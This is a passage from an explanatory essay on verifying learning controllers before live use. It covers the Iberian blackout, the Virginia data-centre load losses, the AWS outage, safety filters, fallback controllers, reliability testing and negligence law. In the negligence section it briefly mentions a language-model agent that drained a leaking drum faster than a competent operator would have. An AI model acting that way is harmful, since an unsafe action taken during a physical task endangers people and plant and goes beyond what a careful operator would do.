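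That morning, generators in distant regions had begun to swing against each other. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how the Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure and damped the oscillations. But the procedure reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down at times, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Staff switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest.

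Generators then began to disconnect to protect themselves from the high voltage:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected. |

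Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and pushed other generators past their limits. The first three steps removed about 2,010 MW, or 8% of Spain's demand. Some household solar panels also tripped, so local networks drew more power from the main grid. This changed the load on the grid's lines and raised the voltage again in some areas.

Much of the equipment that could have opposed the voltage rise did not respond to voltage. Many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power when generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, however high the voltage was. These plants had no feedback from voltage, and a sudden cut in their output made the rise worse. Conventional power stations did have to help control voltage, but the rules required them to match their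 target only 75% of the time, did not specify how fast they should respond and imposed no financial penalty for missing it.

The last barrier was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation runs short. It worked as designed in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps restore the frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

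Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltages at which generators were set to disconnect. Some of those settings differed from the requirements. The official incident scale did not register the high voltage in Spain as a violation. According to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, the voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only periods longer than 30 seconds.

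The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout found no single root cause. In *Iberian blackout* (2026), Janusz Bialek of Imperial College London names overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause. The two views are compatible, since the panel's list of causes includes the voltage rise that followed the damping measures. In both accounts, operators damped the oscillations with measures that made voltage problems more likely, and their procedure did not account for that risk.

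The panel did not list a learning controller in its summary of causes, and it recommended more automation. According to Enlit World, the panel addressed the automatic activation of equipment such as shunt reactors because substantial available capacity had gone unused.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

The loss of load in Virginia on 10 July 2024 began with a failed lightning arrestor on a 230 kV line. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) reconstructs it to the millisecond. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, oversees the reliability of the continent's grids.)

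After a fault, protective equipment disconnects the line and then automatically reconnects it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another, and the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds, and the protective equipment cleared the fault correctly.

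Data centres have batteries to keep their computers running through such dips. Some also count the dips and typically switch the whole site to backup power if they detect three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres.

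The failure came from the combination of two rules that are each sensible on their own. Reconnecting a line restores power quickly after most faults, and counting dips protects computers from an unreliable supply. If more than a minute had separated the line's pairs of dips, no data centre with the typical setting would have counted three dips in a minute, but the line would have stayed out of service for longer after ordinary faults.

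The grid withstood the loss of load. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors. But planners had prepared for large generators to disconnect suddenly, not for this much load to do so. Unlike the power swings from AI training, these load losses do not depend on what the computers are calculating.

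NERC recommended that utilities require models of how large loads respond to disturbances and consider possible load losses when setting automatic reconnection. It also asked whether large loads should have to register with it and whether its standards needed to change. In a presentation that March, NERC (2025) listed the next steps, including drawing attention to this "3 strikes you're out" approach, measuring the risk and working through a Large Load Task Force. In January 2026, NERC (2026) published a second review, about cryptocurrency mines that reduce their load when the voltage dips.

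PJM, the regional grid operator, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power on 22 July 2026 after a fault on a 230 kV line. It was the largest transfer PJM had experienced, two and a half times the size of the first. According to Utility Dive, PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes, and NERC's standard allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the fault had cleared normally and that data centres "are disconnecting too early".

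### The AWS outage

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 affected software, but it shows in unusual detail how automated recovery can prolong a failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the times in Pacific Daylight Time.

The outage began with the internet's address system, DNS, which translates a service's name into the numerical addresses of its machines. At AWS, one program writes plans for the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three copies of a second program carry out the plans independently, so the system keeps working if one copy fails.

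Before applying a plan, each copy checks that the plan is newer than the one in use. One copy had been running unusually slowly, so its check was out of date when it overwrote a new plan with a much older one at 11:48 pm. Another copy had just finished applying the new plan and was deleting old ones, including the one now in use. This removed every address for the database in that region and left the system in a state that the automation could not repair.

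Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, so more than 80% of it came after AWS had fixed the original fault.

The second stage involved the program that manages AWS's physical servers. It keeps a short-term lease on each server and needs the database to renew it every few minutes. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the program tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it fits the pattern of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 am, they began limiting new work and restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

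The network system then fell behind, so new virtual machines started before receiving their network settings and failed automatic health checks even though they were otherwise sound. The checks alternated between failure and success, and the load-balancing system removed machines and put them back. These changing results overloaded the health checker, delaying its checks and causing it to take whole groups of machines out of service. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off this automatic removal, and the available healthy capacity returned to service.

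This last loop resembles the delayed cooling controller in the first section because it acted strongly on measurements that did not reflect the current state of the plant, and its actions made the next measurements worse. AWS chose a remedy familiar from control engineering, a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also switched off the two DNS programs worldwide until it could fix them. AWS had already tested its lease system at scale, and it began building tests of how that system recovers from a failure. The summary describes conventional automation and does not mention a learned component.

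### Failures of control above the controller

Leveson's approach shows that in all five cases, someone or something acted on an outdated model of the situation that another level of control could have corrected.

| Case | What was wrong with the model | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| X-15-3 | The pilot had unreliable instruments and reassuring messages. | Ground control, which had evidence of faults |
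| San Francisco taxis | Waymo's confirmation practice suited a smaller fleet and smaller outages. | Waymo's managers and city emergency planners |
| Iberian blackout | Many generators ignored voltage, and manual switching assumed a slower rise. | The bodies that set duties for generators |
| Virginia | Planners had not prepared for a sudden loss of so much load. | Utilities and NERC, through connection rules |
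| AWS | One program relied on a check that was out of date. | Engineers, who first had to work out a recovery method |

The comparison also shows that keeping a human in the loop would not have prevented all of these failures. People were too slow to connect Spain's reactors and too few to answer requests from Waymo's cars. At AWS, people ended the failure by overriding the automation, and the X-15 pilot might have saved the aircraft by switching off the MH-96. The outcome depended on whether someone with accurate information could act in time. The Iberian cascade took 24 seconds from the first large disconnection to the loss of the connecting lines, while AWS's engineers had hours to respond.

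One can also see the regulator as a slow outer control loop and the data centres' own protection schemes as fast inner loops. In Virginia, the first large loss of load came in July 2024, and NERC's review followed in January 2025. A second loss of similar size occurred in February 2025, and a much larger one 17 months later. Data-centre load grew rapidly throughout. The protection schemes caused these disturbances instead of steadying the grid while the regulator responded.

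This kind of analysis works best in hindsight. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a rule, a test or a supervisor that would have prevented it. The same organisation may have had many similar gaps that never caused harm. Leveson's approach can help engineers look for missing controls before an accident, but it doesn't help them judge which gaps are likely to matter most.

None of these five investigations or company accounts attributes a cascade through public infrastructure to a learning controller, but five cases are far too few to show that it has never happened. The X-15 case comes closest to implicating adaptation itself, but it involved a single experimental aircraft whose controller adjusted gains by a fixed rule from the 1950s. In San Francisco, the failure spread from the power grid to traffic lights, taxis and streets, and the learned driving software was only one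 part of that sequence.

Investigators could also miss a learning controller's part in a failure if nobody recorded the control rule it was using at the time. Barshi and colleagues could plot the MH-96's gains through the flight and identify, to the second, when its limit cycle occurred. BCOOLER retrained every day in the trials with Trane. If a plant with such a controller failed, investigators would need a saved copy of the networks that were running, along with the sensor readings and commands.

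## What can be verified before live operation

Before a controller goes live, engineers have no failure record to investigate, so they rely on proofs about a model of the plant and on tests that leave out part of the real system.

### Proving that a loop settles

A Lyapunov function, the never-rising quantity behind the adaptive-control proofs of the 1970s, also works for fixed controllers. The engineer looks for a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step:

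V(next state) − V(current state) < 0

If the cooling loop from the first section has no delay, each step multiplies the error x by 1 − gk, where k is the gain and g is the actuator's true strength relative to its design value. V = x² therefore shrinks whenever gk is between 0 and 2. At a gain of 0.8, the error shrinks from any starting value with any actuator less than 2.5 times as strong as expected. No number of test runs could cover all these cases. If a disturbance adds at most w degrees per step, the error with an actuator at its design strength no longer goes to zero, but it ends up within 1.25w degrees. Schoellig and colleagues also treat model error as a disturbance with a known maximum size.

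The proof applies only when the reading is current. If readings are two steps old, the same gain makes the loop unstable, and this instability does not appear in the algebra.

A neural network makes V harder to find, so engineers often settle for a bound on how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. For common networks, multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives such a bound. A stable plant and a controller form a stable loop if the product of their largest amplifications is below 1. Failing to prove stability this way is weak evidence of instability, because the bound can be higher than the network's actual largest amplification. For example, if the network has three layers that each amplify by at most 2 and the plant amplifies by at most 0.2, the product is 1.6 and the proof fails. But the network as a whole might never amplify by more than 3, in which case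 the product is at most 0.6 and the loop is stable.

How much engineers can prove about a system before live operation depends largely on how well they can bound the error in what its software has learned. Schoellig and colleagues compare families of methods on this point and give the typical guarantees for each.

| Method | Knowledge of the error | Guarantees it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to data | bounds on the coefficients | stability and limits for every plant within the bounds |
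| Neural-network model | bounds from the network's smoothness | stability, if the bounds are tight enough |
| Gaussian process (a model that estimates its own uncertainty) | probability bands | limits kept with a stated probability |
| Gains computed directly from data | bounds on the noise | stability |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | not modelled | "none intrinsic" |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | estimated by the learned model | safety through an added filter, barrier or Lyapunov function |
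| Imitation of an existing controller | error of the imitation | limits kept, with extra margin |
| Automatic tuning of a standard controller | uncertainty about performance | those of the standard controller |

### Keeping a plant within its limits

A stable loop can still overheat a server hall on the way to its target. Suppose that in each five-minute step the computers warm the hall by 1 °C and a valve with opening u, from 0 to 1, cools it by 2u:

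T(next) = T + 1 − 2u

A hall below its 27 °C limit may already be unable to avoid exceeding it. If a burst of computing raises the heating to 2.5 °C a step for up to four steps, the hall warms by 0.5 °C a step even with the valve fully open, so it must be at 25 °C or below when the burst begins. *Reachability analysis* performs this calculation for more complicated plants, working backwards from the forbidden states to find every state that can still avoid them. The standard method uses a grid, which at 100 points for each quantity needs 10,000 points for two quantities and a trillion for six, so it suits plants with few quantities to track.

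A *control barrier function* avoids the grid. It is a function b that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, such as b = 27 − T for the hall. In a simple form, the barrier condition is

b(next) − b(now) ≥ −α·b(now)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the hall may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step. A safety filter passes on the command closest to the controller's request that meets this condition.

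Suppose the hall is at 26 °C, so b = 1, and a learned controller trained to save energy requests a 10% opening. The model predicts 26 + 1 − 0.2 = 26.8 °C, which would leave a margin of 0.2 °C. The condition requires at least 0.5 °C, so the hall may not exceed 26.5 °C and the valve must open by at least 25%. The filter therefore sends 25%, but it would have passed a request for 40% unchanged. If the controller keeps requesting 10%, the hall temperature approaches 27 °C but never reaches it.

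The filter does not depend on how the controller chose its command, so engineers can add one to model-free reinforcement learning. Schoellig and colleagues do this in a cart-pole example, where the software can push the cart left, push it right or do nothing. They kept the filter on throughout training to hold the cart between −1 and 2.4 on the track. The filtered agent stayed within the limit and reached high scores with less training than the unfiltered one. However, the filter needs a model of the plant, even though the learning method does not. It also enforces only the limit its designers specified, which in this example restricts the cart's position but does not require the pole to stay up.

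Finding a valid b is often the hard part. Schoellig and colleagues note that there is no general method for automating this, and that the resulting safe set is usually smaller than the true one.

### How the guarantee breaks

The table shows the hall's temperature in °C when the learned controller keeps requesting 10% and the filter overrides it.

| Situation | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
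| Model correct | 26.00 | 26.50 | 26.75 | 26.88 | 26.94 |
| Fouled coil, 40% less cooling | 26.00 | 26.70 | 27.19 | 27.53 | 27.77 |
| Commands act one step late | 26.00 | 26.80 | 27.30 | 27.40 | 27.25 |
| Heating of 2.5 °C a step, valve fully open | 26.00 | 26.50 | 27.00 | 27.50 | 28.00 |

With the fouled coil, the hall settles at 28.3 °C with the valve 83% open. Opening the valve further could have held the hall at 27 °C, but the filter's model overestimates the cooling at each valve position. Designing the filter for the weakest plausible coil fixes this but wastes some cooling whenever the coil is clean.

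In the delayed case, a 10% command is already on its way when the filter first intervenes. While the filter is setting the valve, the margin b follows the delay equation from the first section, with α as the gain. At α = 0.5, swings in b die out if the delay is one or two steps but grow if it is three, so the filter could itself make the plant oscillate. A filter that accounts for the delay can predict the effect of the commands already sent and open the valve earlier.

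In the last row, the filter has the right model but computes an opening larger than the valve can deliver. By then, no command helps. Either the hall needed to be cooler beforehand, or the computers need to do less work.

A controller can widen its safety margin where its learned model is uncertain. In another of Schoellig and colleagues' examples, a simulated car learns the shape of the terrain and must obey a speed limit. The car exceeded the limit when its controller made no allowance for uncertainty. Keeping the predicted speed two standard deviations below the limit reduced the violations but raised the control cost. More data from the unexplored stretch lowered that cost again. But they also show that a model with wrong built-in assumptions can make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty, and a margin based on those estimates would be too small.

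"Safe" can also have a weaker meaning, since some reinforcement-learning methods only keep the average violation within a set level. For a server hall, an average of 0.1 degree-hours above the temperature limit per day would permit one three-hour episode a year at 12 °C over the limit.

If the model behind the filter keeps learning during operation, the safe set changes too. Schoellig and colleagues list continual online learning among the field's open problems. The software must adapt to changes in the plant without forgetting what it learned earlier, while preserving its guarantees and staying within fixed limits on computing time and memory. It would often also have to explore conditions it understands poorly, with uncertainty estimates that stay reliable through every update. They call for solving these problems jointly. The problems interact in the hall, where a model updated all winter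 may lose its accuracy for summer, and exploring hot conditions to restore that accuracy uses up the margin that the filter protects.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Another arrangement pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A switch monitors the plant and transfers control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe. Bulusu lists a well-known version, Simplex, among the defences for computer-controlled physical systems. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is practical only for systems designed to allow it, which favours a small fallback over trying to prove everything about a large network.

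The difficult decision is when to switch to the fallback. Suppose the hall's fallback opens the valve fully, and commands take effect one step late. Before the switch allows another command from the learned controller, it must account for the worst case, in which both this command and the one already on its way shut the valve. Together they could warm the hall by 2 °C, so the switch may allow the command only at 25 °C or below. If the real delay is three steps, the same rule lets the hall reach 29 °C, because even a fallback that works perfectly can take over too late.

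Model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues describe, checks a proposed command by simulating it followed by the backup controller. If the simulated system breaks a limit, the method applies the backup at once. A predictive safety filter searches for the best backup trajectory instead of testing a fixed backup controller, so it interferes less but needs more computation at every step.

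The two controllers may also share a weakness. A thermometer that reads 2 °C low gives the same wrong reading to the learned controller, the switch and the fallback. A handover that is safe for one site can disturb a network when many sites make it together, as happened when the Virginia data centres all moved to backup power.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself, so they miss whatever the description leaves out. Testing the actual product can reveal some of the failures that proofs miss, but only fairly common ones.

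If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−pt). That chance falls to 5% when pt is about 3. So a controller must run for about 3/p hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system has no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours of operation without such a failure, or some 3,400 site-years. Fifty sites would need 68 years to accumulate that much operation, and a thousand would need 3.4. If one dangerous failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours, even if nobody changes the software.

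*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the same case for aircraft. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies on test would run for an expected 114 years before the first failure. Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the time enough, because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, about 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures by a factor of less than 4.

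Littlewood and Strigini also explain in less technical terms that if software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, someone who knows nothing else about it should give it even odds of running another 1,000 without one. Claiming much higher reliability requires strong evidence from other sources.

Set-point software may be an exception. Butler and Finelli concede that a feasible amount of testing can achieve very low failure rates if a system acts rarely and a computer can test it much faster than real time. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 360 million decisions in 30 million hours. At a tenth of a second per decision, one computer would test them all in 14 months, and a hundred computers would take about four days. But the plant would be simulated, so any errors in the simulator or in its mix of weather and faults would carry over into the result.

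Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and warns that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing and acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

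Layers of protection reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the learned controller issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and a separate protection system fails to stop one in 1,000 such commands. Together they fail about once in 10 million hours. Testing the controller to its own target takes 30,000 hours, or 25 days at fifty sites, and testing the protection system takes 3,000 dangerous commands in a row without a miss. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the protection system performs no worse than usual in the situations that cause the controller to err. The shared thermometer would violate this condition.

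### Shared software and updates

Adding up hours from many sites assumes that the sites fail independently, but sites running the same software in the same region can fail together. Suppose a fault appears only in a regional heatwave, which comes about once in ten years and overheats all fifty sites. The first year has a 90% chance of passing without a heatwave. If it does, the operator will have 50 site-years without a failure and, treating the sites as independent, will claim with 95% confidence that each site fails less than once in 17 years. Each site actually fails about once in ten years, and all fifty fail together, leaving no healthy site to take over.

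Using different software at different sites gives only limited protection against simultaneous failures. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle correctly, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same probably holds for different models trained on the same records, though the 1993 papers predate such models.

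A software update can restart the count of failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair may introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only another long run without failure gives direct evidence that it has not. If an operator with a thousand sites updates the software every month, each version runs for a total of 730,000 hours. If no failures occur in that time, the record supports a claim of at most one failure in about 240,000 hours, which is about 40 times the target rate. Each version of BCOOLER, the cooling software that retrained daily, ran for 24 hours at each site.

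Some evidence from before an update can still apply afterward. An engineer may be able to show that a change cannot affect a particular function, and the retraining procedure can build up its own record of successes. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts, assuming no prior knowledge. After a year of good daily retrainings, the chance that the next is bad is therefore about one in 367, or roughly one bad version a year at that pace. Engineers also cannot easily tell whether a retraining was good when the faults that matter take years to appear.

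This is a strong reason to keep the safety filter and the fallback fixed while the controller learns. The hours logged on them then still count as evidence after each controller update, as long as the plant stays the same.

### From simulation to limited live operation

Each common form of pre-release test leaves a different part of the system out.

| Method | What is real | What it can reveal | What it misses |
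|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the control rule | behaviour in rare and dangerous conditions | effects missing from the simulator |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | also the control computer and its connections | late commands, overruns, wiring and rounding errors | the same missing effects |
| Shadow operation | live sensor data and the installed software | crashes, missing readings, absurd commands | the effect of the new commands |
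| Staged release | everything, at a few sites | how the plant responds to the controller | conditions that did not occur during the stage |

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the actual control computer operates a simulated plant that runs in real time. Such a test would include the decision times that the language-model experiments left out, and could expose the hidden delay in Bulusu's example of an overrunning task. Bulusu warns that systems can still pass laboratory tests and then fail in the field when drift, timing errors and unfamiliar conditions combine.

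Shadow operation uses the real plant, but the old controller still drives it, so even a long run cannot show how the plant would respond to the new one. The log can also make a good controller look bad. Many controllers add up the remaining error over time and keep adjusting their command until the error disappears. If the old controller holds the hall 0.2 °C above the new one's target, and the new one opens the valve by a further 5% per degree of error at each step, its recorded command grows by 1% a step and reaches fully open after 100 steps. If the new controller had been running the plant, it would have removed the error long before that.

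Shadow data are more useful for checking whether the safety filter's model correctly predicts the next temperature from a command, but only for commands the old controller actually sent.

Some evidence therefore has to come from limited live operation, in which the new controller runs one site in mild conditions, within narrow limits and with the old program ready to take over. Engineers can also start with a low gain and raise it in stages. Suppose the cooling loop has an unsuspected delay of two steps, which makes it unstable above a gain of about 0.62. Ten steps after a disturbance, the swings have shrunk to 4% of their original size at a gain of 0.2, 29% at 0.4 and 71% at 0.55. An engineer who plots these figures can see that the loop is approaching instability before it becomes unstable. The drift in the Rohrs counterexample produces no such warning in the output, so engineers also need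 to monitor the controller's internal parameters.

Short stages rule out only frequent failures. If one site runs for a week without failure, we can be 95% confident that failures average less than one every 56 hours. If ten sites run for a month without failure, that bound becomes about one every 2,400 hours. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, judged it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software operates. A staged release does not change this, but it limits how many people and machines depend on the controller while the operating hours accumulate.

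*Rollback* restores the previous version of the software, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. It doesn't restore the plant, so a hall that has reached 29 °C is still at 29 °C when the old program takes over. Rollback works only if someone can detect the problem and switch back before the plant reaches its limit. A hall at 25 °C that warms by 1 °C every five minutes reaches a 27 °C limit in ten minutes. The 24-second Iberian cascade would have been too fast for any rollback that needs a person's approval.

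## Whether live deployment before verification is professional negligence

Some evidence about a controller can come only from live operation, so the charge of negligence is most plausible when a live deployment has no set limits or acceptance test.

Calling live deployment before verification "professional negligence" can mean that it is legally negligent, that it breaches engineering ethics, or that it is unwise. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused them harm. An engineer can breach professional ethics without causing an accident, and a decision is unwise if it is expected to do more harm than good. A company that tries an untested controller on its own isolated pump may be acting unwisely without wronging anyone. An engineer who approves the same controller for a hospital's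 cooling system may breach a professional code, but the patients have no negligence claim if nothing goes wrong.

A utility may owe no duty even to people hurt in a blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against Consolidated Edison by a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the city's 1977 blackout. An earlier case had established that the utility was grossly negligent. But the landlord, not the tenant, was its customer for the building's common areas, and the court wanted to keep liability manageable.

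Causation is also hard to prove when failures are rare. Suppose a skipped test would have cut the chance of a cascade from 0.5% to 0.4%. If a cascade then happens, there is only a one-in-five chance that the test would have prevented it, and courts usually require better than even odds. If the test would have cut the chance from 0.15% to 0.05%, the odds are two in three. The test removes 0.1 percentage points of risk in both cases, but on these figures alone, a plaintiff would win only in the second. Evidence from logs can change this, for example if the cascade began with a delay that the test would have measured.

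### Reasonable care and professional custom

In an ordinary negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. What other companies do is relevant evidence, but it isn't conclusive. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges that sank in a storm. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers to pick up weather warnings, and going without one was common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. *Navigating the AI revolution duty of care in modern design*, a guide by the law firm Clark Hill, cites a similar Iowa ruling that an entire industry's inaction does not excuse a manufacturer that leaves out a feasible safety improvement.

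Malpractice law, which covers doctors and lawyers, uses custom differently. According to *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), the jury decides only whether the defendant departed from customary practice, usually with the help of expert witnesses, and may not ask whether the custom itself is reasonable. A practice can qualify as customary even if only a minority school of thought within the profession accepts it.

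Choi stresses that customary care, the standard for professionals, is neither higher nor lower than reasonable care. Calling the negligence "professional" can therefore weaken the claim. If most developers released controllers before verifying them, a jury applying customary care would have to accept the practice, while one applying reasonable care could still find the whole industry negligent.

Lawyers also disagree about which standard applies to engineers. Clark Hill says that courts compare architects and engineers with their peers, not with the best available technology. Choi reports that courts have "deprofessionalized" both occupations by second-guessing expert opinion and applying ordinary reasonable care. A plant engineer who did what other engineers do has a good defence on Clark Hill's account but a much weaker one on Choi's.

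Malpractice law has mostly not applied to software developers. An essay in The Texas Lawbook analyses rulings that rejected software malpractice, and predicts that courts will face pressure to change course as AI replaces people who are already liable as professionals. After a single accident, a court might therefore apply different standards to the engineer who approved the installation, the developer who trained the controller and the company that ran it.

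### Engineers who put the burden on the deployer

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) starts with a duty to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. In NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), the engineer Steve Yates applies this duty to autonomous industrial equipment. His main example is a 2023 collision at BHP's Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia. Driverless haul trucks had lost contact with their central system, and an excavator operator had left his cab during the outage. The link came back as he was returning to the cab, and a truck started moving again and reversed into the excavator, but nobody was hurt.

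Yates objects that many such systems keep making decisions locally while the software that limits and logs those decisions runs in the cloud. A satellite link that is available 99.9% of the time can be down for almost nine hours a year, long enough for a controller that acts every five minutes to make about 105 decisions. He wants the limits and logs to run at the equipment. Engineers who find no specification for lost connections should record the gap in the project file, which could later be evidence that they did the analysis.

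He does not call current practice negligent, and he accepts that the older safety architecture still works where AI optimises within limits enforced by conventional interlocks. His argument is therefore compatible with set-point trials like those at Trane's sites. The code is also limited in reach, because many American states let companies' in-house engineers work without a licence, so a licensing board has no authority over them.

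In *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, a mailing-list discussion, the system-safety engineer Martyn Thomas (2023) wrote that people who create risks should have to control them adequately and provide evidence that they have done so, whether or not AI is involved. In the same discussion, Bertrand Ricque, a standards expert at the aerospace company Safran, said designers usually provide this evidence in one of two ways. They list every dangerous state and show that each is improbable enough, or they keep a person in control who can perceive and interpret the situation. Ricque argued that AI makes a complete list impossible because no training set covers every dangerous situation. He suggested postponing the question of acceptability until error rates on test data fell from about 3 in 1,000, the best he had seen in cars, to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million.

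Les Chambers, another participant, had worked on computer-controlled chemical reactors in the 1970s. A separate team there wrote "abort" software that detected well-established dangerous states and overrode the main control program, usually by shutting the reactor down. This partly answers Ricque, because engineers writing such software need to list only the reactor's dangerous states, not everything the controller might do wrong. They can do this far more easily for a chiller plant than for a city street.

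Safety engineers at the University of York take a similar position on generative AI. They want laboratory research, standards shared across industries and specialised methods of safety analysis before anyone relies on it for safe behaviour, and they say it should take a long time to reach such uses. Neither they nor Thomas uses the word "negligent" in these passages.

In the mailing-list discussion, Philip Koopman, the self-driving specialist who found the scale of Waymo's stoppage concerning, proposed that a manufacturer should be liable for negligence if its AI replaces human judgment and then does something that would have been negligent in a person. In later slides, Koopman (2024) asks who is responsible for negligent behaviour when there is no human operator.

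Under Koopman's test, negligence depends on how the system behaves, regardless of how thoroughly it was verified. A developer who skipped verification entirely would not be negligent until the system did something unreasonable. The manufacturer of a fully verified car would still be liable if the car ran a red light. The test works well where courts already know how a careful person behaves, as in driving. It could also cover the language-model agent that drained a leaking drum faster, since a competent operator would probably not have done that. It is less helpful for judging a controller that damps grid oscillations faster than any person could.

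### Whether AI developers should be a profession

Choi argues that courts should apply the customary care standard only when uncertain science forces practitioners to rely on judgment, some bad outcomes are unavoidable as a result, and the service is vital to society. AI modellers choose many settings by trial and error, and competent work still sometimes causes harm. But Choi doubts that AI services are vital yet, so he sees no clear reason to give their makers the deference that doctors receive.

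He favours strict liability for the near term, which makes defendants pay for harm however careful they were. American law applied strict liability to early aviation, when flying was risky and not yet essential. As AI becomes an ordinary part of life, he expects courts to move to reasonable care where experts can agree on baseline standards, and to customary care where they cannot.

Choi therefore disputes the label of professional negligence but would still hold the developer liable. Under strict liability, the victim of a cascade would not have to show that anyone skipped a test. A developer who had verified the controller thoroughly would owe as much after an accident as one who had verified nothing, although thorough verification should make accidents less frequent.

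Choi also expects AI testing to become more objective than software testing. Ordinary software can fail at any point in its code, but a neural network is a smooth function, so its output on one input is evidence of its output on nearby ones. This is only partly reassuring for controllers, because a smooth control rule can still destabilise a plant that differs slightly from the model used to design the rule, as in Doyle's example. Choi also notes that validating changes to models during operation raises difficult questions.

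The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma wants AI engineering to become a profession now. She would require AI engineers to hold a licence before building commercial products, and would introduce standard training, binding technical and ethical rules, and tribunals that can end a career. Choi hesitates to grant professional status mainly because AI services are not yet vital. Sharma argues that the field's youth and lack of agreed standards are reasons to create a profession, which would then develop those standards.

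Sharma's example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in four weeks, and hospitals used them on patients. Reviewers later found "basic errors" in training and testing and judged none of the tools ready for clinical use. Sharma writes that in a licensed profession, such errors in a life-or-death product would be malpractice. Her claim is about the law she proposes rather than current law.

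A licence might also protect an engineer who refuses to release a controller, because an employer could no longer hand the job to an unlicensed colleague. But a licensing exam would have to cover more than the errors in Sharma's medical examples, such as poor data and weak methods. A developer could avoid all of those and still leave a delay out of the simulator.

### Learning from release, and the cost of waiting

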